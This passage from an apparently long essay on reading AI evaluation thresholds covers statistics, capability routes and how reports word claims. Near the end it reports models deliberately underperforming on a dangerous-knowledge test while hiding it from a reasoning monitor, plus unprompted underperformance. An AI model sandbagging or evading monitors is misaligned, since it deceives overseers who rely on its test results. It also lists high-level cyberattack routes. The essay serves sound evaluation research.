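| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

At an 80% threshold, the same faults matter much less. If 1% of tasks wrongly reject correct repairs, a perfect system still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at all 14 tasks.

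Errors in the other direction, where the test accepts failed work, make a false claim more likely. Suppose a weak hidden test accepts half of all failed repairs. A system with a true success rate of 80% will then appear to succeed 90% of the time, and its chance of a perfect record over 14 runs will rise from 4% to 23%. An evaluator who knew about this fault would need 29 straight successes to bring that chance below 5%. To learn the share of wrong verdicts, evaluators have to check some of the successful runs by hand.

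### What finite testing can certify

All these sample sizes rely on chance, either in the system's behaviour or in the selection of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* what any evaluator could conclude from a limited number of tests without looking inside the system.

If an evaluator wants to estimate success rates in m unrelated settings, each to within ε, the number of runs has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε². Twenty settings therefore need at least about 20 times as many runs as one, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. Estimating only the lowest rate takes no fewer runs in the worst case, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which setting is the weakest.

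Overlap between settings can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose three quarters of one company's bugs are in web code and a quarter in database code, while another company has the opposite mix. An evaluator can test an even mix of bugs and use every result for both companies, counting each web result 1.5 times for the first company and 0.5 times for the second. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of runs then depends on how far the settings differ from the shared mix, and grows only logarithmically with the number of settings. This doesn't help an evaluator who has run only repair tasks and wants a success rate for writing tests, since the two tasks have no results in common.

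A claim that a system is correct on every possible input is much harder to certify. Wu and colleagues consider programs, including very simple ones, that answer correctly everywhere except in one hidden block of inputs. For inputs of 64 binary digits, their argument implies that two trillion tests can't reliably distinguish a program with no errors from one with two million. Two million errors is a failure rate of only about one in nine trillion inputs, so tests can still support a claim of 80%, or even 99.99%, success on randomly chosen inputs. The result matters when a single failure is unacceptable or when someone can search for the bad inputs.

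Knowing something about how the system can fail may remove the problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a system is known to compute some parity function, five random tests would therefore reveal that it computes the wrong one about 97% of the time. No comparable guarantee exists for language models.

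The guarantees for random inputs hold only if the system hasn't already seen the test. A system that memorised 14 published repairs during training will succeed at all 14, however well or badly it repairs new bugs. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies an evaluator who can't rule out memorisation and sees only the system's answers on the test inputs. He proves that accurate evaluation is then possible only if a fairly small number of inputs account for nearly all use, and that the number of samples needed grows with the number of those inputs.

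Some uses do have this pattern. Customers of a transit agency's chatbot will often ask how much a monthly pass costs, and the chatbot has to answer correctly, whether or not it memorised the answer. In a collection of Reddit posts, 10,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words account for nearly 93% of all occurrences, so a moderate number of words could be enough to test a speech program. Bugs in private codebases are much less repetitive, so an evaluator needs fresh ones, drawn at random after the system's training ended. The ordinary sample sizes then apply.

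Talwar also distinguishes between estimating a system's performance and ranking it against others. When researchers built new versions of well-known image benchmarks, models scored noticeably lower than on the originals, but their ranking hardly changed. An old benchmark can therefore still show which of two systems is better at repairing bugs, even when it no longer shows whether either reaches an 80% success rate.

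## Combining component results to rule a dangerous capability in or out

A buyer wants evidence that a system reaches a threshold, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often wants evidence that the model falls short of one, for example that it can't break into a large company's network by itself. Developers usually test several of the skills involved and then have to combine the results into one verdict.

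### Routes and the capabilities each one needs

An attacker can usually reach the same goal in several ways. Irregular treats each way as a separate set of minimum requirements, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements in any one set. Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only spear-phish (write deceptive messages aimed at particular people) is irrelevant to this threat. The risk changes dramatically if the model also has even basic skill at exploiting software flaws and at lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others).

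Suppose an evaluator has listed three routes into a network:

| Route | Capabilities needed |
|---|---|
| Deception | Spear-phishing and lateral movement |
| Known flaw | Exploiting a published flaw and lateral movement |
| Cloud account | Finding leaked passwords and changing access settings |

The model poses the threat if it has every capability in at least one row. To rule out the threat, the evaluator has to show that the model lacks at least one capability in every row. A model that can't move laterally can't complete the routes that use deception or a known flaw, but it may still get in through a cloud account. Showing that it also can't find leaked passwords would rule out the cloud account route, the last one listed.

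A single successful attack by any route is enough to rule the threat in, even if nobody has tested the other routes. Ruling it out is harder because the evaluator must also account for routes that nobody listed. If there is a 20% chance that the list omits a route the model could use, no amount of testing of the listed routes can make the evaluator more than 80% confident that the threat is absent.

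Some omitted routes involve a person who supplies what the model can't. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated 23-step network attack called "Doing Life". The model never finished the attack in ten attempts, but reached step 21 in three of them. These results are some evidence that it can't complete the attack alone, but no evidence that it would be useless to someone who can do the last two steps.

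### Showing that a capability is missing

When an evaluator tests for a dangerous capability, the worse error is to believe that a system is below a threshold when it isn't, whereas for a buyer it is to believe that the system is above one when it isn't. The evaluator therefore needs a run of failures instead of successes. To claim with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 10%, the evaluator needs 29 straight failures, the same as the number of straight successes needed to claim that it is above 90%.

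The correction for multiple tests also changes. If a route needs three capabilities, and the evaluator will close it when any of the three seems to be missing, the evaluator has three chances to close it wrongly. Bonferroni's correction then requires 39 straight failures instead of 29. The evaluator can avoid the correction by deciding in advance which capability to rely on. The number of routes requires no further correction, because if one route is open, the evaluator can wrongly rule out the threat only by wrongly closing that route.

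It is much riskier to treat a capability as missing just because the model failed a test for it. Suppose a model has all five capabilities that a route needs, but independently has a 10% chance of failing each capability's test. The model will fail at least one of the five tests 41% of the time, and the evaluator will then wrongly rule out the route.

### Three rules for combining scores

Examiners face a similar problem when an exam has several parts. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate has to pass every part. Under a compensatory rule, the average has to reach the pass mark, so a strong part can make up for a weak one. Under a disjunctive rule, passing any part is enough. These rules correspond to the each-task, pooled and some-task readings of a success-rate threshold.

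The choice of rule can change the verdict on a real model. Irregular has tested several OpenAI models on simulated network attacks, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on evading detection. The average success rates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a model. The 80% threshold is only for illustration and isn't OpenAI's.

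| Model | Network attacks | Software flaws | Evasion | Average | Every part at 80%? | Average at 80%? | Any part at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% | 65% | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 70% | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 82% | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 84% | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests and the software around the models differed somewhat, so verdicts are easier to compare within a row than between rows. Still, evasion scores barely changed from one model to the next, so the verdict under a conjunctive rule (the "every part" column) would have stayed the same.

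Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 28% success rate and Astra 59%. Astra did better on these whole attacks than on the separate evasion tests. An attack can't succeed more often than a step it requires, so many of these attacks must have required easier evasion than the separate tests did, or none. An evaluator who had assumed that the attacks required evasion as hard as in the separate tests would have missed the improvement.

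Irregular's routes suggest applying the conjunctive rule within a route, where every capability is necessary, and the disjunctive rule across routes, where one open route is enough. The conjunctive rule fits only if the evaluator is right about which capabilities are necessary. The compensatory rule fits neither case, since a model that can't move between machines can't make up for it by writing superb phishing messages.

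METR, formerly ARC Evals, nevertheless chose a compensatory rule for its 2024 example protocol on the risks of autonomous systems. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. An evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get a number L, and converts it into a horizon of 4^L/60 hours. Two of the invented profiles in the protocol show what the sum can hide:

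| Time a person needs | Profile with an 8.2-hour horizon | Profile with a 2.8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |

Of the two models, only the one with the lower horizon ever completes the longest tasks. The protocol's example of such a task is to find a flaw in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet. ARC Evals told evaluators to treat this profile as a red flag and assume the combined score is misleading. That is sensible, but it means evaluators can safely use the average only if they also check the individual levels.

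ARC Evals rejected using the best single score because it is much noisier and because one memorised task could decide the result. It also rejected "does the model do this at least once" as a threshold, since a developer could rerun the evaluation until it got the verdict it wanted. These are good objections to letting success on any one task or run decide the verdict. They are weaker against a rule that any one successful route to the capability is enough, because an evaluator can judge each route from many runs.

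### How OpenAI combines its cyber tests

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

The definition uses "or", but OpenAI combined its tests with "and". It studied past incidents that had caused severe harm by either way and found that each had required three skills, so it used one test for each:

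- For discovering exploits, it used professional-level hacking puzzles, scored by whether the model solved each one at least once in 12 runs.
- For operating consistently, it used CVE-Bench, a set of flawed web applications, scored by the average success rate of single runs.
- For automating whole attacks, it used simulated networks, where the model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 runs succeeded.

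OpenAI wrote that "excelling on all three evaluations is necessary but not sufficient" for High. This wording supports an each-task reading, since a model had to pass each test separately, without having to show all three skills in one run. Failing one test was enough to rule out High, but passing all three meant only that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

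Passing doesn't mean the same thing on all three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 simulated network scenarios, or 80%, but a model that succeeds in only one run out of ten on a scenario has an 81% chance of passing it, so this result doesn't mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three runs out of 102 (three at each of 34 challenges). On its own, that difference would be very thin evidence that one model was consistent enough and the other wasn't. OpenAI says it also considered other evidence, but the text of the card gives no numerical threshold for any of the three tests.

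Inferring what is necessary from past incidents is also risky, because people carried them out. An AI system might not need to be consistent if its operator can make thousands of attempts. But a long series of failed attempts is easier to detect, which is one reason OpenAI tests consistency.

OpenAI doesn't repeat the "necessary but not sufficient" rule in the cyber sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards. For GPT-5.6, it instead sorted its tests by capability level, using the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench as evidence about High, and VulnLMP, a long search for exploitable flaws in widely used software, as evidence about Critical. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum, and had replaced VulnLMP with newer benchmarks and expert-led trials.

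Under the Astra card, a model qualifies as Critical "if either of the following conditions is met". The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and in September it concluded that the model did. The strongest evidence came from trials in which experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. In one, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, but Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In another trial, it found a way to gain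 higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

These trials are mainly relevant to the condition about unknown flaws, and meeting one condition is enough. But that condition requires "many" hardened systems, and the card describes success against two. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra. The published evidence therefore supports "some hardened systems" better than "many". OpenAI's verdict still seems reasonable as a precaution.

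A similar question of wording arises with a later model. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These are many flaws, but they are all in the same kernel.

### Three out of four in biology

For biology, OpenAI's rule lies somewhere between "every" and "any". To decide whether a model reaches High, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge. Each has its own threshold based on how experts perform. OpenAI reports these results for Astra:

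| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four scores are above their thresholds. A rule requiring all four would have cleared the model, and a rule requiring only one would have flagged it. OpenAI doesn't say whether two would have been enough. This could easily matter, because Astra exceeds the tacit knowledge threshold only if refusals count as successes. Counting them is a sensible precaution, since a user may get around the refusals.

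A model is Critical in biology if it can help experts with new threats or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI uses four tests of biological design, such as predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells. Astra was below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it isn't Critical. All three rules give this verdict for a model that passes none of the tests, so the result doesn't show which rule OpenAI would apply to a model that passed one or two.

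OpenAI thinks novel design is one of the main obstacles for an attacker, so a model that is poor at this component shouldn't be able to reach Critical. But the tests only approximate that skill, and OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

### What an inability argument rests on

Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is safe enough because it isn't capable of the harm. But OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what a model could do. A result below the threshold therefore shows that the model falls short only if there is also some reason to think its true capability isn't much higher than the result.

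The 2024 protocol gives one such reason. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month of trying, ARC Evals regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. But it adds that the team may have overlooked a simple trick, and that general progress may later make the improvement easy.

In its case against rating GPT-5.6 Sol Critical, OpenAI reported that the model didn't build a working exploit of critical severity for any of the several widely used, well-defended programs it was tested on. This is good evidence that the model doesn't meet the condition requiring exploits of all severity levels, since lacking the most severe kind is enough to fail it. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't meet the condition about new attack strategies. On that question, AISI found that the model could attack at least small company networks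 with weak security once it had access to them, but AISI's simulated networks were simpler than real ones.

OpenAI claimed less in its launch announcement. It said the model hadn't produced a full exploit for Chromium or Firefox by itself "under the conditions tested", and that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. This comes close to admitting that there may be unlisted routes.

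OpenAI also applied the ruling to two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, because they did worse on other tests such as the hacking puzzles. This is reasonable if models that do worse on those tests are also worse at finding severe flaws.

METR had to rely on indirect evidence too. It considered none of its time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, yet it concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a fair judgment about a model that seems close to its predecessors, but the same kind of evidence would be little help if capabilities jumped suddenly.

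Models may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

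Astra was following instructions, so this shows an ability, not a habit. But Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception, found that the model sometimes underperformed on subjects such as biology without any explicit goal in the prompt. One deliberate failure on a necessary component could lead evaluators to rule out a route that the model can complete, whereas a model can't fake a working exploit in a properly checked test.

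### When one success is enough

A low success rate doesn't show that a harmful success is unlikely, because an attacker may try many times. ARC Evals anticipated the objection that a model with a 10% success rate at a task might already be dangerous. It replied that most of its tasks were routine, and that an autonomous system would have to chain dozens of them together. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each of 12 independent steps and can't retry, its chance of completing them all is one in a trillion.

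That reply doesn't work for a threat such as building a biological weapon, where a single success among many attempts would be a disaster. For such tasks, ARC Evals suggested giving the model about ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, retries and one big effort.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most k times the success rate per attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 5%, an evaluator therefore has to show that the success rate is at most 5% divided by k:

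| Attempts by the attacker | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Test runs without a success needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | About 60,000 |

The evaluator needs about 60 failed test runs for every attempt the attacker might make. This is impractical for attacks that take hours to simulate, and ten failures in ten runs are far too few. It is often easier to limit the number of attempts, for example by monitoring accounts and banning repeat offenders. The argument then depends on the safeguards as well as on the model's inability.

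### What a denial covers

People normally take "cannot do A or B" to mean "can do neither", and they understand denied permissions the same way. *An experimental investigation of implicature and homogeneity approaches to free choice* (Tieu, Bill and Romoli) gives the example "Angie is not allowed to buy the boat or the car", which people understand as forbidding both. They take the weaker meaning, that at least one of the two is forbidden, only when the context requires it, for instance if the speaker adds that she is only allowed to buy the boat.

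Linguists disagree about why adding "not" rules out both purchases. If listeners merely infer the free choice reading, the sentence without "not" literally means that she may buy at least one of the two, so denying it rules out both. If free choice is part of the literal meaning, the sentence must also take for granted that either both purchases are allowed or neither is.

The accounts differ if Angie may buy only the boat. The denial is then false on the account in which listeners infer the free choice, and neither true nor false on the other. Tieu and colleagues asked people to judge such sentences in four experiments, and the results were a problem for the inference account. On either account, "cannot do A or B" is the wrong wording in an evaluation report if the system can do A but not B.

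The weaker denial, "did not reach 80% on A and B", is enough to rule out a route to harm that requires 80% on both, because falling short on either one blocks that route. If A and B are separate routes to the same harm, the evaluator must show that the system falls short on each. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical in cybersecurity join their conditions with "or", so ruling out either level requires showing that the model meets neither of that level's conditions.

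"Did not reach 80%" can also mean that the evaluator doesn't know whether the true success rate is above or below 80%. If a system succeeds in 10 of 14 runs, the observed rate is 71%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 92%. It is more accurate to describe such a result as "cannot rule out", as OpenAI said of Astra in August, than as "cannot do".

### The cost of false alarms

A rule that raises an alarm whenever any route looks open will produce many false alarms. With five routes, and an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each, it would flag 23% of harmless models. False alarms can burden legitimate users. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, people who often used its riskier cyber functions had to verify their identity to keep full access. Many of them were presumably defending their own systems.

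The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with an unnecessary precaution. If it would be 100 times as bad, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. The right ratio may well be higher for a minor precaution such as closer monitoring, and may be lower for a drastic one such as cancelling a useful model.

Developers can also respond to an alarm by running a better test before they take an expensive precaution. ARC Evals recommended setting the first threshold very conservatively and, when a model crosses it, often pausing to develop more thorough evaluations. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and the first test flags all five along with 19 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in five is correct, but the developers need to examine just 24 models closely. If the closer examination clears 90% of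 the harmless models it covers, about two harmless models will face unnecessary restrictions.

The second evaluation is the weak point. ARC Evals warned that developers might face intense pressure to design it to give the result they want. It recommended that independent experts and, where possible, the public scrutinise both the new tests and the results.

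## How published reports word these claims, and what wording leaves one reading

Most people learn about an evaluation from a sentence or two in a launch announcement or a news story. These sentences often give one number for several tasks, and readers have to guess how it applies to each.

### A score across 44 occupations

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals from the same field compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo reported that they rate the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the expert's. OpenAI then averages the model's results over all 44 occupations, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

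GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that OpenAI called it the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts on well-specified tasks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reworded this to say that the model "surpasses industry professionals on GDPval tasks across 44 occupations".

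"Across 44 occupations" could mean that the model does at least as well as the expert more than half the time in every occupation (the each-task reading) or only on average (the pooled reading). OpenAI's score is an average, so it supports only the pooled reading. If the occupations count equally, an average of 70.9% means that the model reached 50% in at least 19 of them. In the other 25, the graders could have preferred the human's work most of the time. Journalism could be one of those 25, though a newspaper editor who reads Digital Watch's sentence may well conclude that the model beats her reporters.

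Digital Watch also replaced "at or above" with "surpasses". The original wording counts either a tie or a win as a success, so a model could score well without often doing better than the expert.

Results for an earlier model varied widely by file format, which the average doesn't show. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in blind tests of 220 tasks, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. They therefore preferred the human's work slightly more than half the time, which readers of the headline wouldn't expect. The Decoder reported that the model's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint presentations and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text.

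A score for each occupation would be more useful to most readers, but it needs enough tasks. Gizmodo reports that the full test has 30 tasks per occupation, of which OpenAI published five. With five tasks, a model must succeed on all of them to support a claim that its success rate is above 50%, at the usual 95% confidence. Even then, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% in all 44 occupations would get a perfect score in one or two of them by luck. With 30 tasks, 20 successes are enough to support the same claim about one occupation chosen in advance.

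The word "occupation" also covers work that GDPval doesn't test. OpenAI included an occupation if at least 60% of its component tasks didn't involve physical work. A good result for nurses may therefore mean that the model writes good care plans, but the result doesn't cover the physical part of the job.

Adding occupations can make a claim sound broader even when there is little evidence about each one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 further tasks that bring the total to 80 occupations, 36 of them new, so each new occupation has at most about two of these tasks on average. The new tasks are also longer, with a median of 4 hours of expert work compared with 2.34 for GDPval, so a lower score on the larger set wouldn't show that models are worse at the new occupations.

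OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The heading gives neither a success rate nor a list of professions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test that uses projects in consulting, finance and design. A gain alone supports none of the five readings, because a gain of 6.2 points could be a rise from 40% to 46.2% or from 80% to 86.2%.

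A claim that one model is "better at GDPval" is also incomplete unless it names the version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted GDPval for its own rankings, and on that version GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means that Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

### A low average over eleven fields

Low averages are just as easy to misread. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its benchmark of eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. The fields have equal weights, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

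The best model's average of 12% could come from 100% in one field and about 3% in each of the others, though a hurried reader would probably conclude that the model is weak in every field. The average rules out a score of 80% in two fields, but not in one. Someone worried about cyberattacks therefore needs the cybersecurity score and the number of failures that were refusals. Under30CEO adds that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

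### Kindergartens, floods and meal plans

In November 2026, OpenAI announced results on a new internal test of everyday tasks. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% at finding the right kindergarten after a move, 98% at managing volunteers before a flood, and 90.4% at planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Its overall score was 80%.

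The three results support the claim that the model reaches 90% on each of those three tasks, as long as 90% refers to the test's own scoring. They don't support a claim about everyday tasks in general, for which the relevant figure is 80%. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show that the model reaches 80% on shopping or any other individual task.

Lebanon24's Arabic-language report *أوبن إيه آي تطوّر قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي لإنجاز المهام اليومية* changed the scope of the results by introducing them with OpenAI's claim that its models had become better at everyday tasks such as shopping and budgeting. It then gave the three high scores without the 80% beside them. A reader would naturally take the three tasks as typical and expect a score above 90% on shopping too.

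Lebanon24 also called the scores "accuracy", which suggests that the model found the right kindergarten in 93.1% of runs. But users wrote the rubrics for judging the answers, and a rubric can give partial credit, so the figure may instead be an average of partial scores. A success rate of 93.1% at one task requires at least 29 runs, and 90.4% requires at least 52, while an average of partial scores could produce the same figures with far fewer. The difference matters to a parent because an answer can meet most of a rubric's requirements and still recommend a kindergarten with no free places.

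### Exploits and patches

In another claim from late 2026, which closely resembles the running example, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reported that the system turned hundreds of bugs into working exploits and wrote a patch for each flaw. An exploit here is a program that uses a flaw to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

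The joint reading is that the system produced both a working exploit and a correct patch for each of the 948 flaws. The published counts show that 948 distinct flaws had at least one working exploit, but they don't include how many of the patches were correct. Ten days after the search began, the kernel's maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws. This is weak evidence about the quality of the system's patches, because most of the reports were still under discussion and the maintainers may have written their own fixes.

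The headline mentions only the exploits, so it at least gives the number for the right task, but anyone who reads no further will think of the project as an attack tool. The opening sentence, read alone, may lead people to believe that OpenAI has produced 948 good repairs.

The counts don't give a success rate either. The agents found 2,308 possible bugs, reproduced 1,724 of them, and built 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948. Dividing 948 by 2,308 gives 41%, and dividing it by 1,724 gives 55%. Neither figure is the chance that the system can exploit a given bug, because the agents tried only the most promising bugs and several possible bugs could come from one flaw. The "single run" in the headline was one pass through the whole process, which included a great many separate attempts and cost $1.2 million.

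A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In an earlier test, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. An attacker, who only wants control of the machine, would count all 200 as successes, but a maintainer who wants proof that a particular bug is dangerous would count only 180.

### What reporting standards ask for

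*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a threshold. Under the standard, developers should report the number of test questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should also say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test.

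However, the standard's 28-question checklist does not require reports to give results by component, or to state whether a threshold applies to every component or to the average. The nearest requirement is to report the number of subtasks in tests where the model acts as an agent.

In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, but adds that about 30% of the questions concern techniques unlikely to be useful for most kinds of misuse. A model could fail all of those questions, answer 85% of the rest correctly, and still score just under 60%. Even if it guessed a quarter of those questions correctly, it could get almost 75% of the rest right and stay below 60%. A separate score for the more relevant questions would keep the developer from wrongly concluding that such a model lacks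 the skill.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, later used it to audit the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which included stating what result would disprove the developer's conclusion. The developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the audit shows what they did without it.

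The audit also describes a case where a different definition of success changed the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. The test's designers later required every correct answer, which makes each question a compound task. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

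*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report an evaluation's context and the reasons for its design. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing every score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite score, a benchmark, a "split" such as algebra within a mathematics test, and a scoring rule.

The split comes closest of these to a result by component. With one split for repairs and another for tests, a reader can check the each-task and pooled readings, but can't determine the joint rate, because the split scores don't show which successes came from the same run. Evaluation Cards also draws on a public repository that can store results for individual test items. With paired scores for every run, readers could calculate all five rates. However, the framework's main headings don't include the scope of a threshold, and evaluators may leave fields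 empty.

A standard that also asked for component results would help only if developers filled in the fields, and many would probably leave them blank. When Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

### Five sentences for five readings

Some published sentences can be read only one way. Artificial Analysis wrote that GPT-6 Astra "passes every criterion on 31% of attempts" at a test of professional documents. The words "every criterion" and "attempts" make this a claim about meeting all the criteria in the same attempt. IBTimes UK was equally clear when it described a pass^5 result as the share of questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts. That share was 62.5%, so the average success rate on a single attempt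 was between 62.5% and about 91%.

The sentence "The system reaches 80% on bug repair and test writing" needs only a few more words to be as clear:

| Reading | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Joint | In at least 80% of runs, the system both repairs the bug and writes a working test. |
| Each-task | The system repairs the bug in at least 80% of runs and writes a working test in at least 80% of runs, but not always in the same runs. |
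| Pooled | The system's success rates for repairs and for tests average at least 80%, and one of them may be lower. |
| Some-task | The system has a success rate of at least 80% on at least one of the two tasks, though not necessarily on both. |
| Either-outcome | In at least 80% of runs, the system repairs the bug, writes a working test, or does both. |

Publishing the counts is often better. A report could say, "The system attempted each of 100 randomly chosen bugs once, with a single prompt asking for both a repair and a test. It repaired the bug in 94 runs, wrote a working test in 93, and did both in 90 (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%)." These two sentences give the joint and individual rates. A reader can also work out that the individual rates average 93.5% and that 97 runs produced a repair, a working test, or both.

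### What a report has to state

A reader needs six facts to tell which readings a result supports:

- What counts as one success, including whether partial credit contributes to the score and whether an unintended route counts.
- Whether the evaluator scored the components in the same runs or in separate ones, and whether the prompt was the same.
- For tasks with alternatives, who chose between them. If the system chose, the report should give the number of attempts and successes for each alternative.
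- How much each task counts in an average, with the score for each kind of work next to the overall score.
- How many tasks there were, how many runs the system made at each, and how many runs or tasks the evaluator left out.
- The threshold, what it applies to, when the evaluator chose it, and the interval around the observed rate.

Readers can easily miss that a score leaves out some tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which Fable used a fallback model. The exclusion may be reasonable, but nine tasks are more than 7% of the test, so leaving them out could affect a 5.5-point lead.

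### Whether the detail is dangerous

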